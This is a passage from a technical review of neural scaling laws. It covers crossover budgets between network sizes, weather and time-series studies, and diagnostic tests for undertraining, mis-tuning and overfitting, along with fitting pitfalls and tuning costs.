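A network of 10 billion parameters matches one of 1 billion at a training budget of 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. With the refitted exponents, this crossover budget grows with parameter count N as N^1.95, so it is about 90 times higher for networks of 10 and 100 billion parameters. The crossover budget is lower when the increase in size is modest. A network of 2 billion parameters matches the 1-billion one at about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifth of the budget for the 10-billion one.

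The crossover budget also depends on the training recipe. In the formula, an optimiser that gets twice as much out of each token halves the crossover budget, and Volkova and colleagues measured about that advantage for Muon over AdamW in one family of networks. Settings copied from a small network raise the crossover budget, because they make the larger network learn less from each token. If the settings are bad enough, the larger network may never overtake the smaller one.

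For Chavarro Polania's networks of 39.8 and 50.3 million parameters, the formula predicts a crossover at about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1.3 billion tokens for the smaller network. At the speed Liu measured, that takes about 52 minutes, and the measured crossover on the A100 fell between 10 and 60 minutes. I would not read much into the agreement, because the networks were trained with a different optimizer (Muon) and different text from the Chinchilla runs, and they are about as small as the smallest network in those runs.

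### Weather models

A weather emulator is a network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, usually six, without a physical simulation. Most emulators learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of decades of past global weather. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers of 15 sizes, from 0.7 to 457 million parameters, at compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The peak learning rate fell with network size, from 0.0015 for the smallest to 0.0005 for the largest. Each network trained once at a constant rate, with a separate cooldown for each budget over the last 5 per cent of that budget's steps.

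At each training budget, the loss fell and then rose as network size increased. The best size grew as C^0.584 and the number of training examples as C^0.431, where C is the training compute. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 3.8 times larger and is trained on 2.7 times as many examples. At the largest budget, the network closest to the best size had 204 million parameters.

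These valleys mix the effect of network size with the effect of repeating data. The team had only about 333,000 training examples from ERA5, and at many budgets the rising side of the valley became visible only when they included runs that repeated the data. Limiting the analysis to runs that made a single pass through the data left too few clear valleys to fit. The parabolas also fitted less well at the two largest budgets, where the curves were flatter.

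Subramanian and colleagues then tested the law beyond the range used to fit it. The law put the optimal network size at 379 million parameters for 3 × 10²⁰ operations and 1.23 billion for 2.25 × 10²¹. They trained networks of 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters. The training losses came close to the prediction, but the validation losses levelled off at about 0.005, higher than predicted. Overfitting is the most likely explanation, since the two networks had gone through the data about 6 and 14 times.

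A second run of the 1.24-billion-parameter network, with dropout and much stronger weight decay, narrowed the gap between training and validation loss but levelled off at about 0.006, and the team stopped it after 120,000 of the planned 288,000 steps. This is only weak evidence that regularisation cannot help, because the run was unfinished and tested one combination of settings, and the team had not tried a higher learning rate at this size. Kim and colleagues had to retune weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together before their larger language models recovered.

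Some of the short runs were plainly undertrained. Training stopped before 10,000 steps for two networks, while their validation loss was still falling fast, and their forecasts of a typhoon had visible seams between the patches of the map. Forecasts from the same networks had no seams after longer training.

The study also contains a case in which a larger network did worse with the same examples, the same number of steps and nearly the same compute. A weather transformer cuts the map into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so its compute depends on the size of the patches as well as on the number of parameters. With about 20 trillion operations per step and 20,000 steps, the best networks had these validation losses:

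| Patch width, in grid points | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 million | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 158 million | 0.0074 |
| 8 | 638 million | 0.0081 |

The 638-million-parameter network has enough parameters, but it works with a quarter as many patches as the 158-million-parameter one, so its map is coarser. This disadvantage is unrelated to undertraining or overfitting in the usual sense, and the rule C ≈ 6ND covers it only if D counts patches.

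In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five existing designs on the same data and validation loss, using more than 430,000 hours of processor time. GraphCast passes messages along a mesh that covers the globe, AIFS combines a graph with attention, Aurora and Pangu are transformers that attend within windows, and SFNO works on the frequencies of the weather fields.

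In all five designs, larger networks had lower losses than smaller ones that had processed the same amount of data, which agrees with both scaling laws. The size of this advantage depended on the amount of data, most clearly for Pangu, whose larger versions had only a small advantage after 15 terabytes and a bigger one after 30.

At equal compute, the best size differed between designs. For GraphCast and AIFS, the loss mostly kept falling as Yu's team used smaller networks and more data, so the best network was near or below the smallest one they tried. Pangu's loss depended almost entirely on the amount of data. The paper describes the curves for Aurora and SFNO inconsistently, as having clear minima in a figure caption but as mostly showing one side in the text. Aurora's smallest possible version was 64 numbers wide, the width of a single attention head, so the team couldn't look for a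 minimum below it.

The differences between Yu's results and Subramanian's are at least partly due to the training budgets. Yu's runs used at most about 10¹⁸ operations and never repeated the data, so they are a cleaner test of undertraining, but their largest budget is only a sixtieth of Subramanian's largest fitted budget. A weakness of Yu's runs is that they used a single learning rate for each design. For AIFS, that rate caused spikes in the loss of the largest network, which suggests that it was close to the highest rate at which the network could train stably. Yu's team also tried μP on that network, but the validation loss was consistently worse. Some of the large networks in these comparisons may therefore have been mis-tuned as well as undertrained.

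Yu and colleagues also found that wide networks beat deep ones with about the same number of parameters in all five designs. Subramanian's team, with more compute, saw a slight preference for depth. They suggested that narrow networks are bottlenecked at small scale and that depth becomes more useful once width is sufficient. Chavarro Polania's results with language models are consistent with this. At ten minutes, the width penalty had nearly vanished but the depth penalty had not. In the same study, the winners of five batches of random settings all had 6 layers, and four of them had the higher width ratio. Extra width may start to help at a smaller budget than extra depth, though none of these studies was designed to test that.

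All of these results are for a single six-hour forecast step. In practice, emulators forecast several days ahead by feeding each forecast back in as input. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, reused Subramanian's networks and measured errors up to ten days ahead. The average error over all weather variables still fell regularly with scale, but many individual variables stopped following the trend at long range. A larger emulator can therefore have a lower average error and still be no better at forecasting, say, humidity a week ahead.

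### A time-series model that breaks the pattern

*Pythia* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a grid of network sizes and training lengths for a forecasting model from the payments company Ant International. The model, which is unrelated to the language models called Pythia, forecasts series such as electricity use, road traffic and share prices, and can also take in text about events. In the first stage of training, part of the network learns to predict an internal summary of the future values. In the second, that part stays fixed and a decoder learns to turn the summary into a forecast.

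The team trained models of five sizes for 10,000, 30,000 or 50,000 updates in each stage. The score below is the forecast error divided by that of a simple method that repeats the previous season, so lower is better and 1 matches the simple method. The parameter counts cover only the part trained in the first stage, because all sizes share a large frozen encoder taken from an earlier model.

| Size | 10,000 updates | 30,000 updates | 50,000 updates |
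|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (30 million) | 0.6879 | 0.7079 | 0.7189 |
| Small (40 million) | 0.6999 | 0.6981 | 0.7152 |
| Medium (49 million) | 0.7231 | 0.7108 | 0.7103 |
| Large (66 million) | 0.6955 | 0.7125 | 0.7132 |
| XLarge (82 million) | 0.7130 | 0.7207 | 0.7340 |

The best size moved from Tiny to Small to Medium as the budget grew, and the same sizes were best on a second measure, which scores the forecast's whole probability range. The other results don't fit a simple crossover, in which larger networks overtake smaller ones once they have trained for longer. Large was second best at 10,000 updates, ahead of Small and Medium. XLarge got worse each time training was extended, although an undertrained network should have benefited most. The best score also got worse with each increase in budget, from 0.688 to 0.698 to 0.710. Medium was best at 50,000 updates mainly because Tiny and Small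 had deteriorated.

Within each column, all five sizes had the same number of updates and the same batch size. The scaling laws favour the larger network under these conditions, but several things could have prevented it from doing better here. The learning rate was the same for every size. The first stage had about 18 million different training windows (stretches of a series), and 10,000 updates draw about 10 million while 50,000 draw 51 million, so the longer runs must have repeated data. The test also consists of forecasting tasks whose mix differs from that of the training series, so a network can predict its training data better and still score worse.

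The results are also noisy. Each cell is a single run. Tiny beat Large by 1.1 per cent at 10,000 updates, and Medium beat Large by 0.4 per cent at 50,000. Changing the batch size moved individual scores by up to 3 per cent, up or down depending on model size and budget. Scores also depended on how the team divided updates between the stages. With 60,000 total updates and twice the batch size, Medium scored 0.697 when the first stage got 50,000 of them and 0.721 when that stage got 10,000.

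Dai and colleagues say that these reversals alone do not prove that overfitting, too little data or too few parameters caused them, and that the reversals do not amount to a scaling law. I agree. The models' trained parameter counts also differ by less than a factor of three, which is too narrow a range to separate a trend from this much noise.

### Quantum states and reinforcement learning

Weather and language models train on data that already exist, but some networks have to generate their own. One example is a neural quantum state, a network that represents the state of many interacting quantum particles by assigning a number to each possible arrangement of them. Training adjusts the network to make the particles' energy as low as possible. At each step, the computer draws arrangements from the network's current state and uses them to estimate the energy and how to reduce it.

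Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained transformers to find the lowest-energy states of magnets on square and triangular grids of up to 400 sites. They measured accuracy by the V-score,

V = (number of sites) × (variance of the energy)/(average energy)²

which is zero for the exact state. They increased compute mainly by adding layers, from 2 to 8, while every run had the same 10,000 steps and the same learning rate.

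The V-score fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 1.29 for the easiest magnet and 0.40 for the hardest, in which the forces between neighbouring sites conflict. Doubling the compute therefore divided the V-score by about 2.4 for the easiest magnet and 1.3 for the hardest. Within this range, larger networks did better than smaller ones when trained for the same number of steps.

The trend stopped with deeper networks. Rende and colleagues tested up to 20 layers on one of the square magnets, with 144 sites, and the V-score levelled off beyond 12. Too few samples per step may have been the cause, since a poor estimate of the energy gives noisy updates. But the V-score levelled off again when they raised the number of samples from 16,384 to 20,480. They therefore suspect the optimiser, which may fail to find a good solution in a very deep network.

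The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Increasing the number of samples by 25 per cent is a weak test of whether sampling matters. The team also did not report retuning the learning rate or training the deep networks for longer, which would have distinguished mis-tuning and undertraining from a limit of the architecture. The published V-scores are the best of three runs with different seeds, which would hide part of the problem if deep networks fail more often on an unlucky seed.

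Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, has the same feature, because the network's behaviour determines what it sees. In *Scaling laws for a multi-agent reinforcement learning model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, on Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength grew as a power of network size as long as compute was not the limit, and the best size grew with the compute budget. Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after the same amount of training data. However, these games have exact rules, and the program can generate as many games as it has compute for. The result may not extend to tasks where experience is scarce and the network learns repeatedly from the same few episodes.

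### Can a smaller network catch up by training longer?

Under the Chinchilla formula, a smaller network can match a larger one's loss by training on more text, as long as that loss is above the limit the smaller network would approach with unlimited text. The amount of text it needs rises steeply near that limit.

Chavarro Polania's longest runs show a small network close to that point. After 24 hours on the A100, the 6-layer network had a loss of 0.939, higher than the 8-layer network's 0.926 after 12 hours. Doubling the time from 12 to 24 hours lowered the smaller network's loss by only 0.003, so closing the remaining gap would take far longer, if it is possible at all. On the L40S, the 6-layer network's loss after 24 hours was also higher than the larger network's after 12. With two seeds per network, the exact gaps are uncertain, but the order was the same in every pairing.

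Training a smaller network for longer has worked when it was still far from the lowest loss it could reach. In *EvoLM*, for example, the smaller model beat the larger one on tasks at equal compute. Yu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for weather models, and advise training smaller models for longer rather than large ones too briefly.

A network can match a much larger one if it is trained with more compute. GraphCast has 37 million parameters, and its forecasts up to ten days ahead are roughly as good as those of Subramanian's 204-million-parameter transformer. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast used about 10²¹ operations, including a final phase of training on longer forecasts, against 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for their transformer. GraphCast's main training phase covered 9.6 million examples, and the transformer's covered roughly 0.7 million. The smaller network therefore used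 about 12 times the compute and 13 times the examples. The two have different architectures, though, and GraphCast needs about as many operations per example as the transformer despite having fewer parameters.

Extra training can also make a small network worse. Pythia's Tiny version scored 0.688 after 10,000 updates per stage but 0.719 after 50,000, which moved it from first place to fourth. A separate 30,000-update run improved during the second stage but still finished behind the 10,000-update run, which suggests that the longer first stage or the different learning-rate schedule caused the damage. A fair test of whether a small network can catch up therefore has to try several run lengths and keep the best.

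## How can one tell which limit a large network has hit?

The final losses don't show why a larger network did worse than a smaller one, because undertrained, mis-tuned and overfitting networks can all end with the same loss. Five tests, run in order, distinguish these causes, and the first needs no new training.

### Five tests

If training repeats its data, the first test is to compare the training loss with the held-out loss. A larger network that has a lower training loss than a smaller one but a higher held-out loss is overfitting, and it needs fewer passes over the data or stronger regularisation. If both losses are higher, the next two tests help to find out why.

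*How to scale your HEP ML models* describes a more precise version of this test. It compares the run's training loss with the loss that a well-tuned network of the same size would reach on the same number of fresh examples. A network can get below that loss only by memorising, and in the guide's runs on particle jets, the validation loss began to rise once the training loss fell below it. A network with 31.5 million parameters did best with 5 passes over 10 million jets and with 17 passes over a billion jets.

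The second step is to re-tune the learning rate at each size, by training each network at several rates, each double the last, until the rate with the lowest loss has a higher-loss rate on both sides. These runs should include the final learning-rate decay. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters at up to five learning rates and a range of batch sizes. The rate that gave the lowest loss after the decay was up to four times the rate that gave the lowest loss before it. At the same settings, larger networks also gained more from the decay, so leaving it out biases the comparison against them. Porian and colleagues found that leaving out the decay hardly changed how the best size grows with compute, but it could still matter when ranking two particular networks.

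Training the smaller network again on only as many tokens as the larger one gets helps identify the limit. Neither scaling law allows the larger network to do worse in this comparison, so if it does, wrong settings are the most likely cause.

The third test is to lengthen both runs, with a schedule planned for the new length. The learning rate needs checking again, because at any given batch size the best rate in Ajroldi's runs fell as the token budget grew. If the gap closes, the larger network was undertrained. If its loss levels off above the smaller network's, more compute will not help, and the likely causes are some other setting, the optimiser or the design of the network.

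Fourth, one can plot an isoFLOP curve with sizes on both sides of the minimum. An undertrained network sits on the rising right-hand side, and the minimum moves towards it as the budget grows. If the smallest network has the lowest loss at every budget, the curve has no left-hand side and does not yet show the best size. This happened on small datasets in the physics guide. In one of its experiments, with fewer than about 100,000 jets, a single tiny network had the lowest loss throughout, and network size began to matter only with more data.

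A fifth test is to compare the measured gap with the gap that a fitted law predicts. A larger gap than predicted suggests mis-tuning or overfitting on top of undertraining. The law should come from similar runs, and the test can't reliably detect differences smaller than the law's error. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their smaller networks and used it to predict the losses of their 1.7-billion-parameter network, the typical error was 0.017. The errors were systematic, because extra text helped large networks more than the formula predicts. A variant that raises the sum of the capacity and data terms to a power, about 0.41 in their fit, cut the error to 0.006. It still predicts a lower loss for the larger network at equal tokens.

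### An invented case

The losses in this example are invented, but they closely follow the refitted Chinchilla law wherever the networks are well tuned. A team trains a network of 200 million parameters on 10 billion fresh tokens and one of 2 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Both runs take the same compute and use the small network's learning rate, 0.002.

| Comparison | 200 million parameters | 2 billion parameters |
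|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, copied learning rate | 2.90 | 3.60 |
| 1 billion tokens each, copied learning rate | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| Equal compute, learning rate tuned for each | 2.90 | 3.17 |
| Five times the compute, tuned again | 2.70 | 2.69 |
| Ten times the compute, tuned again | 2.64 | 2.56 |

Each network sees its text only once, so the team sets overfitting aside. The law predicts losses of 2.90 and 3.16, a gap of 0.26, but the measured gap is 0.70. The large network also does worse than the small one when both train on the same number of tokens, which suggests that its settings are at fault.

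The team then halves the large network's learning rate four times, starting from 0.002. The losses are 3.60, 3.31, 3.19, 3.17 and 3.28, so the best rate is near 0.00025. The small network still does best at 0.002. Using that rate for the large network therefore caused 0.43 of the gap, and the remaining 0.27 is about what the law predicts for training on too little text.

Longer runs confirm this. With five times the compute the two networks are level, and with ten times the large one's loss is 0.08 lower. On an isoFLOP curve at the original budget, loss is lowest, at 2.89, near 300 million parameters, so the large network was about seven times too big for that budget. Its learning rate was badly tuned, and once that was fixed it was still undertrained. If the team had lengthened the runs without changing the learning rate, the gap might never have closed, and the large network would have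 looked like a bad design.

### How the choice of runs moves the answer

The last two tests depend on which runs go into the curve, and published studies often leave that unclear. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, 19 provided the analysis code, and 13 trained any network with more than 2 billion parameters.

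Li and colleagues also trained their own networks, with 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and refitted the Chinchilla law under different choices. The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest network and 0.001 for the largest, and using one rate for every size changed the fitted law greatly. Using 0.001 throughout gave the lowest fitting error, lower even than the fit to properly tuned networks. Using 0.004 throughout gave the law closest to Hoffmann's published one. So neither a close fit nor agreement with a published law is evidence that the networks were well tuned.

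The range of runs included in the fit matters as much. The law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the best ratio below 18 at budgets above 10²² operations, while the law fitted only to runs with at least 22 put it above 22. Dropping the largest networks also shifted the predicted ratio substantially.

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, measured how far such choices move the exponent that relates the best size to compute. They trained 22 transformers of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, in many shapes, on 350 billion tokens each. They then estimated the exponent in two ways, from the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and from a fit of the Chinchilla formula:

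| Runs used | From the lowest losses | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All, constant learning rate | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With a final cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

With an exponent of 0.458, a hundred times more compute calls for a network about 8 times larger, and with an exponent of 0.799, one about 40 times larger. The highest figures come from runs beyond 120 billion tokens, where even the 2-billion-parameter networks have about 60 tokens per parameter. All these runs are well above the Chinchilla ratio of 20, so they are of little use for locating the minimum.

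The runs with half the learning rate and those with a cooldown went no further than about 110 billion tokens, so they are best compared with the second row. Relative to that row, halving the learning rate changed the first estimate by only 0.014, while the cooldown changed it by 0.098. The formula's estimates vary less, but on the same full set of runs its estimate differs from the other method's by 0.24, a larger difference than almost any change of data produced.

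Fitting too few network sizes also shifts the result. McLeish and colleagues picked five of their networks that resembled five of Hoffmann's and refitted the exponent on each set. It fell from 0.697 to 0.632 for their own networks and rose from 0.513 to 0.612 for Hoffmann's.

Even with perfect measurements, an isoFLOP curve can mislead if the model sizes are badly chosen. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* generated noise-free losses from known laws and fitted a parabola to each curve. When the two exponents were equal and the sizes were centred on the true minimum, the method recovered the law exactly. With Hoffmann's original exponents and sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best, the method underestimated the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ operations by 5 per cent. With one exponent three times the other, the error was 23 per cent.

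A narrower range of sizes reduces this error but makes the method more sensitive to a misplaced centre. If the centre drifts away from the true minimum as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too. In the worst combination in these simulations, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 35 per cent.

Real studies have the same problem. For the published curves of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the formula did. At the scale of the largest Llama 3 model (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations), that error would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The two methods agreed after off-centre and nearly flat curves were discarded.

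### Why the fitted constants are unstable

A direct fit also has a weakness, because the data barely determine A and B in the Chinchilla formula. In a noise-free example from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the fitting error curved about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest. The steep directions corresponded to the exponents α and β, and the flat ones to A and B. A fitting program can therefore find the exponents and stop before it has found A and B, because the error is barely falling. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated B at 529 with a standard error of 1,300.

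The result of the search can depend on where it starts. Li and colleagues found that a search starting from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost where it began on the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. A search from 4,500 starting points gave a better fit to the same runs.

Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values directly. The program then has to search over only α and β, and in the same example the ratio of steepest to flattest fell from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to about 11. This recovers the right constants if the formula describes the networks, but it can't correct a wrong formula.

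Two sources give opposite advice on how to estimate the lowest possible loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* recommends fitting the whole formula, but it tested the methods on losses generated by that formula. *How to scale your HEP ML models* recommends fitting only the best loss and best size at each level of compute. Its test used small networks that learned to imitate a fixed random network, with added noise that set the lowest possible loss at 0.0100. The curve through the best losses gave an estimate of 0.0101, and the full formula gave 0.011. Real networks resemble the second test more, since their losses follow the formula only approximately. It is safest to use both methods and treat the difference between their estimates as part of the uncertainty.

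### A recipe for fair comparisons

The physics guide combines these precautions into one procedure:

1. Scale the initialisation and learning rates with width and depth, using a refinement of μP and CompleteP, so that nearly the same base learning rate suits every size.
2. At one reference size, vary the learning rate, batch size and token budget together, and fit a formula for the best learning rate and batch size.
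3. Find the best ratio of width to depth at each size. In the guide's runs it grew as the square root of the number of parameters.
4. Train a grid of sizes and token budgets with the predicted settings, including groups of runs with equal compute.
5. Estimate the best size in three ways: from the lowest losses, from isoFLOP curves and from the full formula.

For networks that identify the particle behind each jet, the three methods gave exponents of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.49. An earlier scaling study of nearly the same network found 0.10. The guide attributes the higher exponents to better-tuned settings and more data.

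To compare designs, the recipe fixes only the training budget and uses each design's own best size, amount of data, shape and settings. The best size can depend on the design. A jet classifier that also trained on four related tasks did best with a larger network and less data than one trained on the main task alone. Comparing the two at a single size would have favoured one of them.

The grid in step 4 takes a lot of compute, much of it used on networks that turn out to be far from the best size. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed with successive halving. Every network first gets the same small amount of compute. The ones with the lowest losses each get more in a second round, and this repeats until few remain.

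The basic version of this method favours small networks because their losses fall sooner, so it can discard a large network for being undertrained. Schram and colleagues therefore added a statistical model that predicts the rest of each loss curve, and kept the networks with the lowest predicted losses.

They tested both versions on transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With 20 networks, the smallest budget used 98.7 per cent less compute than fully training them all, but its best loss was 0.59 higher than the best from full training, or 0.67 higher without the predictions. Ten times that budget used 93 per cent less compute than full training and reduced the gap to 0.36. Using the predictions led to better networks but did not consistently give a better scaling law. The test covered only the best loss at each level of compute, not the network size that achieves it, so diagnosing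 a problem with size still requires some longer runs.

### What tuning costs at large size

Compute spent on tuning can't be used for the final run. As a rough estimate from the refitted Chinchilla law, a network of the best size trained with 6 × 10²⁰ operations reaches a loss of 2.35. If a team instead divided that compute equally between nine tuning runs at full size and one final run, the final loss would be about 2.62. Few mis-tuned networks do that much worse unless training diverges, so tuning a large network at full size is rarely worth the compute.

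Tuning on small networks takes much less compute. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026), testing nine settings for an 8-billion-parameter model at full size took 1.02 × 10²² operations. Testing them on networks of 100 and 500 million parameters and extrapolating took 92 per cent less, which is still about 70 per cent of one full-size run. Taking that much compute from the fixed budget of a single run would raise its loss by about 0.05, by the same rough calculation. In the GPT-3 test in *Tensor Programs V*, tuning lowered the loss by about that much but used only 7 per cent of the main run's compute, which by the Chinchilla law is worth less than 0.01 in loss.

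The computing time spent on tuning is easier to justify when many runs share the results. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tuned networks of 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters, with three random seeds per setting, and used the fitted rules for every later run. The largest sweeps are harder to justify. Schaipp notes that the runs behind *Predictable Scale* (2025), a study of the best learning rates and batch sizes, took nearly a million processor hours. The reduced set of runs was enough to fit Schaipp's three-term law, but not to fit the best batch sizes directly. The direct fit gave an exponent of 0.21, compared with 0.57 from the full sweep.

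Extrapolated settings are approximate. Ajroldi and colleagues predicted the best learning rates for their 1.7-billion-parameter network to within 28 per cent on average, and the best batch sizes to within 10 per cent. Predictions from other studies differ from one another by more. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, predicted a best rate of 0.00051 at a batch of 33 million tokens. Another developer's formula for the same optimiser gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for the schedule. The report found that its prediction depended strongly on the validation data and the formula it fitted.

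The published rules disagree most about oversized networks. The table gives the factor by which three of them lower the learning rate when a network becomes ten times larger, assuming the best batch size each time:

| Rule | Ten times the tokens | Same tokens | A tenth of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| *Predictable Scale* | 2.5 | 5.2 | 10.5 |

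In the first column, where the amount of text grows with the network, the rules nearly agree. In the last column, which compares networks at fixed compute, they give values from 2.3 to 10.5. Porian's rule has no term for tokens because that team tuned at 20 tokens per parameter, so it strictly applies only to the first column. A learning rate extrapolated for an oversized network may therefore be several times too high or too low. A sweep on a network of intermediate size, with as few tokens per parameter as the large one will get, would catch much of that error with a fraction of the compute of a full-size sweep.
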